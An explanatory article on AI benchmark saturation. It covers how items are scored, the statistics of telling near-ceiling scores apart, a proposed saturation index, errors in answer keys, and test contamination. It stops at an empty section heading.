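# Benchmark saturation and measuring AI progress beyond single-shot questions

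## Benchmarks, single-shot questions and what "solved" means

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. In the best-known benchmarks for them, a model gets one question, gives one answer, and earns a mark if the answer matches the answer key. This format is called single-shot question answering, and for years its scores were the usual evidence of how fast AI was improving.

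By the autumn of 2026, that evidence had become weak. Most such tests are saturated, meaning that frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) score so close to the maximum that nobody can reliably tell them apart by their scores. Researchers have turned to harder questions and to long tasks that a model carries out in steps, and some now test models on goals that have no answer key.

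### How an answer gets its mark

A single question or task in a benchmark is an item, and the program, model or person that decides whether the answer is right is the grader. In the simplest scheme an item is worth one point or none, and the score is a fraction:

score = items answered correctly ÷ items in the benchmark

A system that solves 23 problems out of 48 therefore scores 48%.

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a now-famous multiple-choice test, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. One sample question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options A (75), B (76), C (22) and D (23). The correct answer is B, since 100 − 25 = 75 and the first number also counts; anyone who forgets to count it will get A. The prompt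 ends with the word "Answer:", the model assigns a probability to each of the four letters as the next piece of text, and a program takes the most probable letter as the model's choice. A model that puts 40% on B and 35% on A gets the same point as one that is certain of B. The floor of the test is about 25%, the score from pure guessing.

Short answers take more work. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, assembled 2,500 expert questions, of which 24% are multiple choice and the rest need a short exact answer. One concerns a small paired bone in the tail of hummingbirds: how many paired tendons does it support? The answer is a number, which sounds trivial to check, but a program that compares characters would fail a model for writing 0.5 where the key has 1/2. The organisers therefore use a second language model as the grader, a judge model. It receives the question,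 the response and the correct answer, with instructions to pull out the final answer, say whether it matches, allow a small margin on numerical problems, and make no attempt to solve the problem itself. In their worked example the key is

cos(π/n) / [2(1 + cos(π/n))]

and the model under test wrote

cot(π/n) / [2 cot(π/2n)].

The two look different, but tan(π/2n) = sin(π/n) / (1 + cos(π/n)), so they are equal, and the judge model marked the answer correct.

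Both formats grade only the final answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that a right answer can come from memory or a shortcut, so it is unclear how far even very hard question sets test reasoning. Phan and colleagues were aware of this problem and encouraged question writers to revise questions that a model had answered correctly through faulty reasoning, for instance by adding more options.

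### What the scores are for

Benchmarks are most commonly used to compare models, and a saturated test can make such comparisons badly misleading. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, collected published scores in August 2026. Sarvam-105B, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI, scored 90.6% on MMLU. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 90.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so on MMLU alone Sarvam-105B appears level with a recent leader. But it scored 78.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, against 64.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Agarwal and Jain ran none of these tests themselves, and the developers chose which results to publish, but selective reporting is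 unlikely to explain the gap of more than 50 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

Forecasters like benchmarks because they can check a prediction against a score on a set date. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters predicted the best MMLU score for June 2022 and June 2023. Their average prediction for 2022 was 57.1%, but *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported 60% for a model called Gopher that December. For June 2023 they predicted 63.4%, but *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported 67.6% for Chinchilla in March 2022, fifteen months early. Predictions can also be too high. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but on Lee's figures the leading model was still at 44.7% in April 2026.

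Benchmark scores also inform safety decisions, such as whether a model needs tighter access or stronger filters before release. Phan and colleagues offered policymakers Humanity's Last Exam as a common reference point for discussing risks and governance. A model that fails basic questions about a dangerous subject probably can't give much help with it, but an easy test can't establish whether a model that answers them all could. Humanity's Last Exam is not well suited to these safety decisions either, because its organisers barred questions related to weapons of mass destruction.

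### One test after another

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine language tasks into one average score. The best average at launch was 70.0. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported that the best average had reached 83.9 by 24 May 2019, and that non-experts given brief instructions and 20 examples per task averaged 87.1. Within about six weeks, a model scored 88.4. "Human level" on GLUE meant beating these briefly trained non-experts, which is a much lower bar than the phrase suggests.

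For *SuperGLUE* (2019), Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and added six others. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but the models of the day could not. One item gives the statement "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and two possible causes: the sun was rising, or the grass was cut. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that about a year after the benchmark's release, the best models were essentially at human level again.

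With MMLU, the difficulty shifted from what any fluent reader can do to what people have to study. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the paper's estimate for experts, partly an educated guess, was 89.8%. Most models in 2020 scored close to chance. According to Lee's figures, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Nearly all the gain came in the first three years. Little room remained after that because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which makes an honest score much above 93% impossible.

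GPQA, released in late 2023, raised the level to graduate science. It lasted well, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, called it "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). Two harder tests followed GPQA. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in late 2024, with hundreds of original problems in advanced mathematics. Phan and colleagues published Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, with questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries. They tried each candidate question on several leading models. After more than 70,000 attempts, they had about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly, and human reviewers chose from those.

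The table also includes ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few examples, and FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest regular tier.

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Latest best score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 48.9% (UnifiedQA) | 90.6% (Sarvam-105B, August 2026) | 71 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | – | 94.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026) | 33 |
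| Humanity's Last Exam (question set changed) | January 2025 | 13.4% (o3-mini, text-only questions) | 64.7% (Claude Opus 5, with tools, August 2026) | 19 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | – | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026) | 17 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (question set changed) | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 |

The August 2026 scores come from Agarwal and Jain, who looked at only four frontier models, so higher scores may exist. Their survey has no launch scores for GPQA Diamond or ARC-AGI-2. They note that the frontier developers in their survey no longer report MMLU, so the MMLU row ends with a model that is not at the frontier. Both FrontierMath scores come from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

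Part of the pattern in the last column is automatic, because a test from 2025 cannot have lasted 71 months, so the column alone doesn't prove that tests now saturate faster. Comparing similar stretches of the scale is fairer. MMLU scores rose about 43 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4, over roughly 30 months, while Tier 4 scores rose more than 90 points in 14 months.

Even that comparison needs care, because the questions and testing conditions changed. Scale AI, which ran the exam with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the public part of Humanity's Last Exam shrank from 2,700 questions to 2,500 after release, as outsiders flagged problems and the organisers removed questions that a web search could answer. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, but Epoch published a corrected set of 43 in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). A month before the correction, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported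 a record 48% on the original problems for a Google system that could make as many model calls as it needed. The corrections probably account for some of the rise from 48% to 97.6%. The low starting scores are also partly artificial, because Phan and colleagues admitted only questions that the models of the day got wrong. They warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

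### How much of the format is solved

The best score is above 90% on four of the five tests in the table, and it is fair to call those tests "solved" if that means they have little room left to measure improvement in the best models. The exception is Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score is 64.7%. The true gap is probably smaller than the remaining 35.3%, because expert reviewers disputed an estimated 15.4% of the public answers. A high score on one hard test also doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 a week after it scored below 50% on Humanity's Last Exam.

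*Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026), by a mathematician who helped to write Tier 4, describes scores indistinguishable from zero for models of April 2025, about 10% that October and 90% by the summer of 2026. It concludes that AI can now solve a generic, well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. The scores don't support a conclusion that broad, because Tier 4 excluded problems whose whole point is a proof. As the paper explains, every answer had to be a single exact number so that nobody would need to check a proof. Phan and colleagues are more cautious about their own exam. They say high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

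The line between answering a question and doing a task has also blurred. In February 2025 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from roughly 9% to 26.6% when OpenAI entered deep research, a system that spends five to 30 minutes gathering information before it answers (Fortune, 2025). Deep research is an agent, a model that completes a task in steps, using tools and seeing the results. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it through a task. In He's example, a chatbot of three years ago asked for the seventh digit of 23/145 would have guessed, with a one-in-ten chance of being right, while a model in a harness hands the division to a program. A score "with tools" therefore measures the model and its harness together. An open-ended task is one for which nobody can fully specify success in advance or mark the result against an answer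 key.

In May 2026 Epoch AI described the old style of test as having four features. The items were text only, short enough for an expert to finish one in several hours, easy to grade, and doable by human experts, who did better on them than the models. Epoch thinks this combination is now obsolete and that a new test has to give up at least one of the four.

Giving up the first part costs the least. Epoch's staff laid out the labelled pieces of some IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and had them find the step in which each piece first appears. Top models got around 40%, and the questions are still quick to ask and mark. Longer tests might be sequences of card games or large programming projects, such as writing a C compiler as good as the ones people use. For work that is hard to mark automatically, Epoch suggests using existing judges, as at the 2025 International Mathematical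 Olympiad, where the official judges marked the AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. A test can also use problems that nobody has solved but whose solutions a program can check. All of these take more time and money to build than a list of exam questions.

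## Why scores near the ceiling stop separating models

Suppose one model answers 190 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond correctly and another answers 186. Their scores are 96% and 94%, so a leaderboard would rank the first higher. To tell whether the first model is better at graduate science, we need to know how far two scores can differ by luck, which researchers seldom report. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

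### The standard error of a score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another draw would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of this variation.

Let s be the share of the whole pool that a model would get right. A single item is then worth 1 with probability s and 0 with probability 1 − s, and its average value is s. The squared distance from that average is (1 − s)² for a right answer and s² for a wrong one, so the variance of one item is

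s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s² = s(1 − s)

The variances of independent items add up, so the number of right answers out of n has variance n × s(1 − s). Dividing that number by n to get a score divides the variance by n², and the square root gives

standard error of a score = √(s(1 − s) ÷ n)

In practice the measured score stands in for s. With 198 questions, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points at 96% and 1.7 points at 94%. For the difference between two independent scores, the two variances add:

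standard error of a difference = √(1.4² + 1.7²) = 2.2 points

The gap of two points is therefore 0.91 standard errors. Researchers usually call a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time. They would produce a gap of at least 0.91 standard errors about 36% of the time. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from 2.3 points in favour of the second model to 6.3 points in favour of the first.

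### Why high scores make it worse

The product s(1 − s) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 100%, so scores near the ceiling have smaller errors. At first, this seems to make a gap of a given size easier to detect there. A two-point gap between 50% and 52% would be only 0.4 standard errors on the same test.

As scores approach the ceiling, the gap between two models' scores shrinks faster than the sampling error. In each row of this table, model B makes half as many mistakes as model A on a test of 198 questions.

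| Model A | Model B | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 20 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 80% | 90% | 10 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 96% | 98% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Halving the mistakes is arguably the same kind of improvement in every row, and anyone who relies on the model would notice it. The test detects it easily in the first row, but the result is hard to tell from luck in the last row. This happens because the gap between the two scores shrinks in proportion to the remaining mistakes, while its standard error shrinks only with their square root.

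### How many questions a comparison needs

The same formula, turned round, gives the number of questions needed to detect a gap of a given size:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ gap²

Here V is the variance of the difference on a single question. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For scores of 96% and 94%, V is 0.96 × 0.04 + 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.0948, and n is about 1,860, more than nine times the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. With 198 questions, a model would need a true score of about 99% to have an 80% chance of showing a significant lead over the 94% model.

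Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap between models takes 969 questions, assuming their difficulty ranges evenly from very hard to very easy. He recommends that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. Many of the hardest tests have far fewer, because expert questions are expensive to write. On the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, a single problem is worth 2.3 points.

### Comparing two models question by question

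Part of the error in comparing two models disappears if both answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for almost every model, and a question that both models miss gives no evidence about which is better. The comparison depends on the questions that only one of them gets right.

In the GPQA example the stronger model misses 8 questions and the weaker one misses 12. Suppose they share five of those misses. Then the stronger model alone gets 7 questions right, the weaker one alone gets 3, and

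standard error of the paired difference = √(7 + 3 − 4² ÷ 198) ÷ 198 = 1.6 points

This is down from 2.2, and the gap rises to about 1.3 standard errors. Miller gives an equivalent formula for analysts who have only the two standard errors and the correlation r between the models' marks:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

The shared misses in the example correspond to a correlation of about 0.49, which reduces the number of questions needed for a reliable comparison from about 1,860 to just under 1,000. To make this reduction possible, developers only have to publish their results for each question, or at least the correlation.

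Even with pairing, 190 against 186 can't be significant at the 5% level, whichever questions each model got right. At best, the stronger model gets everything the weaker one gets, plus four more questions. If the two were equally good, each of those four questions would be a coin toss, and four tosses fall the same way 12.5% of the time. With one answer per question, the smallest lead that could be significant is six questions, or three points, and only if the weaker model gets nothing right that the stronger one misses.

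Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how this can change a decision. Dreadnought leads by about three points on a coding test and a multilingual mathematics test, and Galleon leads by 2.5 points on another mathematics test, which has 5,000 questions. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, so Dreadnought's higher scores on two of the three tests are weak grounds for choosing it.

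A second source of luck is that a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Asking each question several times and averaging the marks reduces this part of the error. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, four answers per question halve the variance of a score, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from which questions the test happens to contain. In a paired comparison on 198 such questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

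On multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, the analyst can remove the luck in answering with less compute by scoring the model on the probability it gives the correct letter. A model that puts 40% on the right answer earns 0.4 of a point.

All of this assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may miss several questions. When Miller grouped the questions by passage, the standard error for an Anthropic model roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

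### Where the formula itself breaks down

If a model gets every question right, s is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero. That would mean we could be certain how the model would do on the whole pool, which a test of 20 questions, or even 198, can't justify.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual formula for confidence intervals is unsafe for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 sets of results, with 3 to 100 questions each and a known true score, and counted how often the calculated interval contained that score. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an old alternative that never has zero width or extends past 100%.

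The Wilson interval differs only modestly from the usual interval on GPQA Diamond. For 190 right answers out of 198, the usual interval runs from 93.2% to 98.7%, and the Wilson interval from 92.2% to 97.9%. For a perfect 198, the Wilson interval still starts at 98.1%. The choice of interval matters more on small tests. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 corresponds to 42 problems out of 43, for which the Wilson interval runs from about 88% to above 99%.

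### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single number, the saturation index, to measure whether a benchmark as a whole has stopped being useful, something that comparing two models doesn't settle. The index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores on a leaderboard with the expected error.

The calculation has three steps. The first replaces the number of questions n with a smaller "effective" size, the square root of n. The second divides the gap between the first score s₁ and the fifth score s₅ by its standard error at that size:

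R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n)

The third turns R into a number between 0 and 1:

saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the top five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the scores spread out, the index falls towards 0. An index of 0.9 or more counts as very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, and below 0.01 as very low.

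Suppose the first and fifth scores on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, are 96% and 94%. If the test's size is taken as the square root of 198, about 14, the standard error of the gap is 8.2 points, R is 0.24 and the index is 0.94, "very high". For the same scores, using the full 198 questions gives a standard error of 2.2 points, an R of 0.91 and an index of 0.43, "moderate".

The same thing happens with real results. Akhtar and colleagues give details for five benchmarks, and the last column of this table shows their index recalculated with every question counted.

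| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index with √n | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (borderline high) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.01 (very low) |

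Akhtar and colleagues take the square root to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, since the benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. On a test with 100,000 questions, a gap of a third of a point between two models near 95% would be statistically significant, but a different prompt could easily have caused it. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly argue that the effects of prompt choice and small differences in test procedure may be as large as the gaps between leading models. So it is reasonable to assume more error than the sampling formula gives.

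The square root is a crude adjustment, though, and probably too strong for most tests. For Humanity's Last Exam, it gives an R of 1.23. The paper counts a gap below 1.96 standard errors as no difference, so the top five models would be indistinguishable, yet the paper also describes this exam as still separating models strongly. With all 2,500 questions counted, the gap is 8.7 standard errors.

Survey statisticians have a more principled way to shrink the size of a test, which is to measure how much its questions overlap. If questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the effective size is

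n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Qiu (2026) tested this approach on two benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. The first, GSM-Symbolic, fills in templates to make many variants of the same school mathematics problem. The correlation between variants was about 0.74, so by this formula, 100 problems made from ten templates are equivalent to only about 13 independent ones. The second, SWE-bench Verified, contains programming tasks from 12 software projects, and 40 tasks from two of them were equivalent to about 26 tasks picked at random.

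Taking the square root would reduce 100 problems to 10 and 40 tasks to about 6. This assumes that an ordinary test's questions are near-copies of one another, which seems wrong for GPQA Diamond, because experts wrote its questions individually, without templates.

### Saturation and stagnation

The top models can also be impossible to tell apart when their scores are well below a benchmark's ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than saturation. It may happen because the models share a weakness or because the scoring is noisy.

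A stagnated test, unlike a saturated one, may start separating models again when a better kind of model is developed. In conference slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2 as an example of stagnation that can end after a breakthrough in model design. Anyone who had retired that test while its scores were flat would have missed the later jump.

The index can't make this distinction because it has no term for how far the scores are from the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the top. LiveBench has the highest index of the five benchmarks in the table, 0.99, though its leading scores are around 79%. The paper describes this case as stagnation, but the index puts it in the "very high saturation" category.

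A simple remedy is to look at the top score and the index together. Majumdar (2026) did this for four kinds of task in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. Mathematics tests with a high index all had nearly perfect top scores, which is saturation in the full sense. Six of seven writing benchmarks also had a high index, but most had top scores well below the maximum.

Majumdar's explanation is that writing has a lower ceiling. A story prompt leaves out what a particular reader will like, so no model, however capable, can reliably produce the story that reader wants. If so, some apparent stagnation is permanent. But the evidence is thin. The index's standard error formula assumes that each item is marked right or wrong, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that scores from judge models need their own error estimates. A high index on a writing test may therefore reflect the wrong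 formula or a noisy grader as much as a real limit.

### What sixty benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. They selected tests that appeared in at least five of 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, then added some widely cited tests and others that filled gaps, such as tests in languages other than English. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, and the analysis covers 14 that might affect saturation, such as age, number of questions, answer format and whether the questions are public.

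Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the study's 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high. In a statistical model that included the benchmarks' properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older tests were more saturated, and larger tests were less so. Private test sets and open-ended answers, two common defences against saturation, offered no detectable protection.

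The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the index is calculated. When the researchers used the top three models instead of the top five, only 48% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The share was 23% when they ignored test size and 18% when they used the full number of questions. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation was much more stable, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 between versions of the index. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than others than of how many are saturated. And since the index has no term for the ceiling, some of the 29 must be cases of stagnation, as LiveBench is.

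The effect of test size is partly built into the formula. If the first and fifth scores stay at 96% and 94%, the index is 0.94 with 198 questions, 0.81 with 2,500 and 0.66 with 10,000. So large tests would look less saturated in this study even if their scores were just as close together. The advice to write more questions is still sound, because a larger test has a smaller error.

The effect of age on saturation is plausible but weakly supported. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. It appears more consistently in the model that includes all the properties. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually tune their models to any test that stays fixed for years, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Older tests are also easier because their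 writers aimed at weaker models, which could explain some of the trend.

The finding about private tests is the weakest, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. At the overall saturation rate of 48%, four benchmarks would all be unsaturated by chance about 7% of the time. The similarity between the four private tests and the rest therefore rules out very little. Keeping questions private may still help against contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

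The comparison of answer formats is better supported, with 28 closed-ended tests and 31 open-ended ones of similar age. Even so, the 95% interval for the difference in saturation rates extends about 26 percentage points on either side of the estimate. The study makes it unlikely that open-ended answers are a strong defence against saturation, but it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Tests written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age, and the paper's abstract presents this as a main result. Age still complicates this result, because the crowdsourced tests in the sample were older on average. Multilingual tests no longer looked more resistant than English-only ones after the researchers accounted for their being about 16 months newer.

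### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues say that if an AI benchmark is valid and covers a clearly defined ability, scores bunched near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. On this view, the test has served its purpose, and researchers can move on to something harder.

A saturated test can still be useful when the absolute score matters more than the ranking. A company that needs a model to sort invoices may not care which of five models is best, as long as all of them are good enough. It can also run the old test on each new version to check that performance hasn't dropped.

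But showing that a model is good enough can take more questions than ranking it against others. By the Wilson interval, a perfect score on 198 questions is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.9%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, a model would have to answer more than 3,800 questions without an error.

Scores near the ceiling are good news only if the test is valid. If the questions cover only the easy part of a subject, or if models have found a shortcut, every model can pass without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Akhtar and Reuel call saturation on a test with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about a model's capabilities is settled. They are particularly worried about regulation, where official lists of benchmarks may change more slowly than the tests become outdated.

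## Wrong answer keys and questions seen in training

The standard error measures how much a score could vary with the choice of questions. It doesn't account for two common problems, wrong answer keys and questions the model saw in training. When the key is wrong, a correct answer is marked incorrect, so wrong keys usually lower scores. Training on a question, or on thousands like it, usually raises scores and makes a correct answer weaker evidence of ability. The published score doesn't show how large either effect is.

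### What a wrong key costs

Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, and s the share that a model truly answers correctly. If the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key, then on average

measured score = s × (1 − e)

If 5% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%. These errors matter little while models are weak, but they account for most of the lost points once models are strong. A model with a true accuracy of 60% loses 43 points, only 5 of them because of wrong answers in the key, while a model with a true accuracy of 99% loses about 6 points, 5 of them for that reason.

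Wrong keys also make good models harder to tell apart. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 97% and 99% on a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. With a perfect key, the standard error of the two-point gap is 1.4 points, so the gap is 1.4 standard errors. With 5% of keys wrong, the models score 92.2% and 94.1% on average. The gap shrinks only slightly, to 1.9 points, but its standard error grows to 2.5 points, so the gap is only 0.75 standard errors.

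Comparing the models question by question undoes most of this effect. Both models miss every question with a wrong key, so those questions drop out of the comparison. If their other misses are independent, the gap is back to 1.39 standard errors.

This comparison assumes that neither model ever matches a wrong key, but a model may make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, or may have seen the key in training. If the 99% model matched none of the wrong keys, the 97% model would get the same measured score by matching 38% of them, and a higher score by matching more.

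Wrong labels in a test set can change which model ranks higher. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) reported wrong labels in the test sets of ten standard benchmarks, including ImageNet, a large image-recognition test. With ImageNet's labels corrected, the small image classifier ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the share of originally mislabelled images in the test was increased by 6%. The larger model had apparently been better at reproducing the mistakes in the labels.

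### What the audits found

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), 14 experts checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand, 100 from each of the 57 subjects, and traced questions to their original source where they could. They recorded what was wrong with each faulty question, such as unclear wording, a wrong key, or more than one right option. The 6.5% error rate for MMLU comes from the resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux. Virology had the highest error rate, at 57%. Attempts to repair the questions automatically did poorly, even when the types of error were already labelled.

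A model can still be marked correct on a faulty question. If two options are right and the key lists only one, a perfect model has an even chance of choosing the listed one. MMLU's true ceiling is therefore probably a little above 93.5%.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes an audit that requires less manual review. The researchers ran leading models on fifteen existing benchmarks, inspected the questions where a model disagreed with the answer key, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. They call the cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks". Leading models still made real mistakes on these sets, even on elementary word problems. Errors in the original keys had made those mistakes hard to see. The method misses an error in the key when all the models give the same wrong answer as the key.

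The two audits overlap on 100 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, and they agree on all but one. In that case an expert working on MMLU-Redux had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

It is much harder to agree on the correct answers to research-level science questions. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for biology, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam by having an AI agent search the scientific literature and human experts review a sample. It estimated that 29% of the answers conflicted directly with published research. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gives oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, which lasted less than a millisecond, and theorists predict that it isn't a gas under ordinary conditions. The exam's organisers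 later had experts review a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated the rate of disagreement at about 18%.

The organisers' selection method probably made this worse. Their filter kept only questions that models got wrong, so a question with a wrong key almost always passed. About 19% of all attempts passed. If 3% of attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up about 16% of the remaining questions. Human reviewers then had to catch these errors in subjects where few people can check an answer quickly.

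Several groups have since tried to correct the exam. HLE-Verified, a 2026 re-check of all 2,500 questions, accepted about a quarter of them unchanged, revised a little under half, and marked the rest as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation of an answer, so these shares don't show how many answer keys were wrong. Leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, now lists the original exam among the "legacy evaluations" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

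The largest correction so far is Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath in June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The last column of this table gives the maximum score that each audit would imply if models could not earn marks on faulty questions. The true maximums are probably higher, because some faulty questions still have a usable answer key.

| Benchmark | Audit | Faulty or disputed | Implied ceiling |
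|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | *Are We Done with MMLU?* | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, public questions | The exam's organisers | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse | 29% | 71% |
| FrontierMath before June 2026 | Epoch AI | 42% | 58% |

### Three kinds of exposure

The simplest kind of exposure is a test question copied into the training data. Developers train models on text from much of the web, where many benchmarks are freely available, sometimes with answers. A model that has read a question and its answer may be able to repeat the answer without being able to work it out. Keeping questions private is the obvious defence, but Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that it slows saturation.

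A model can also train on items that only resemble the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to do this deliberately during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The method scores a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark questions. The developer then trains a small program to predict those scores, uses it to rank the whole collection, and keeps the documents most like the tests. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to any question, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so the model gets a lot of relevant practice but sees few, if any, copies of the questions.

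The last kind can occur without any test material in the training data. A developer can test several versions of a model and release the one with the best score. Suppose ten versions, each with a true score of 94%, take a test of 198 questions. The standard error is 1.7 points, and the best of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the best score would be about 2.6 points too high. Versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions, which reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.49 between their marks, the best score would still be about 1.9 points too high, nearly as large as the gap between 94% and 96%.

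Developers can make the same kind of choice earlier, when they decide what to train on. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) note in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that Google and Meta chose the training data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing the benchmark results of different mixes.

### How researchers detect exposure

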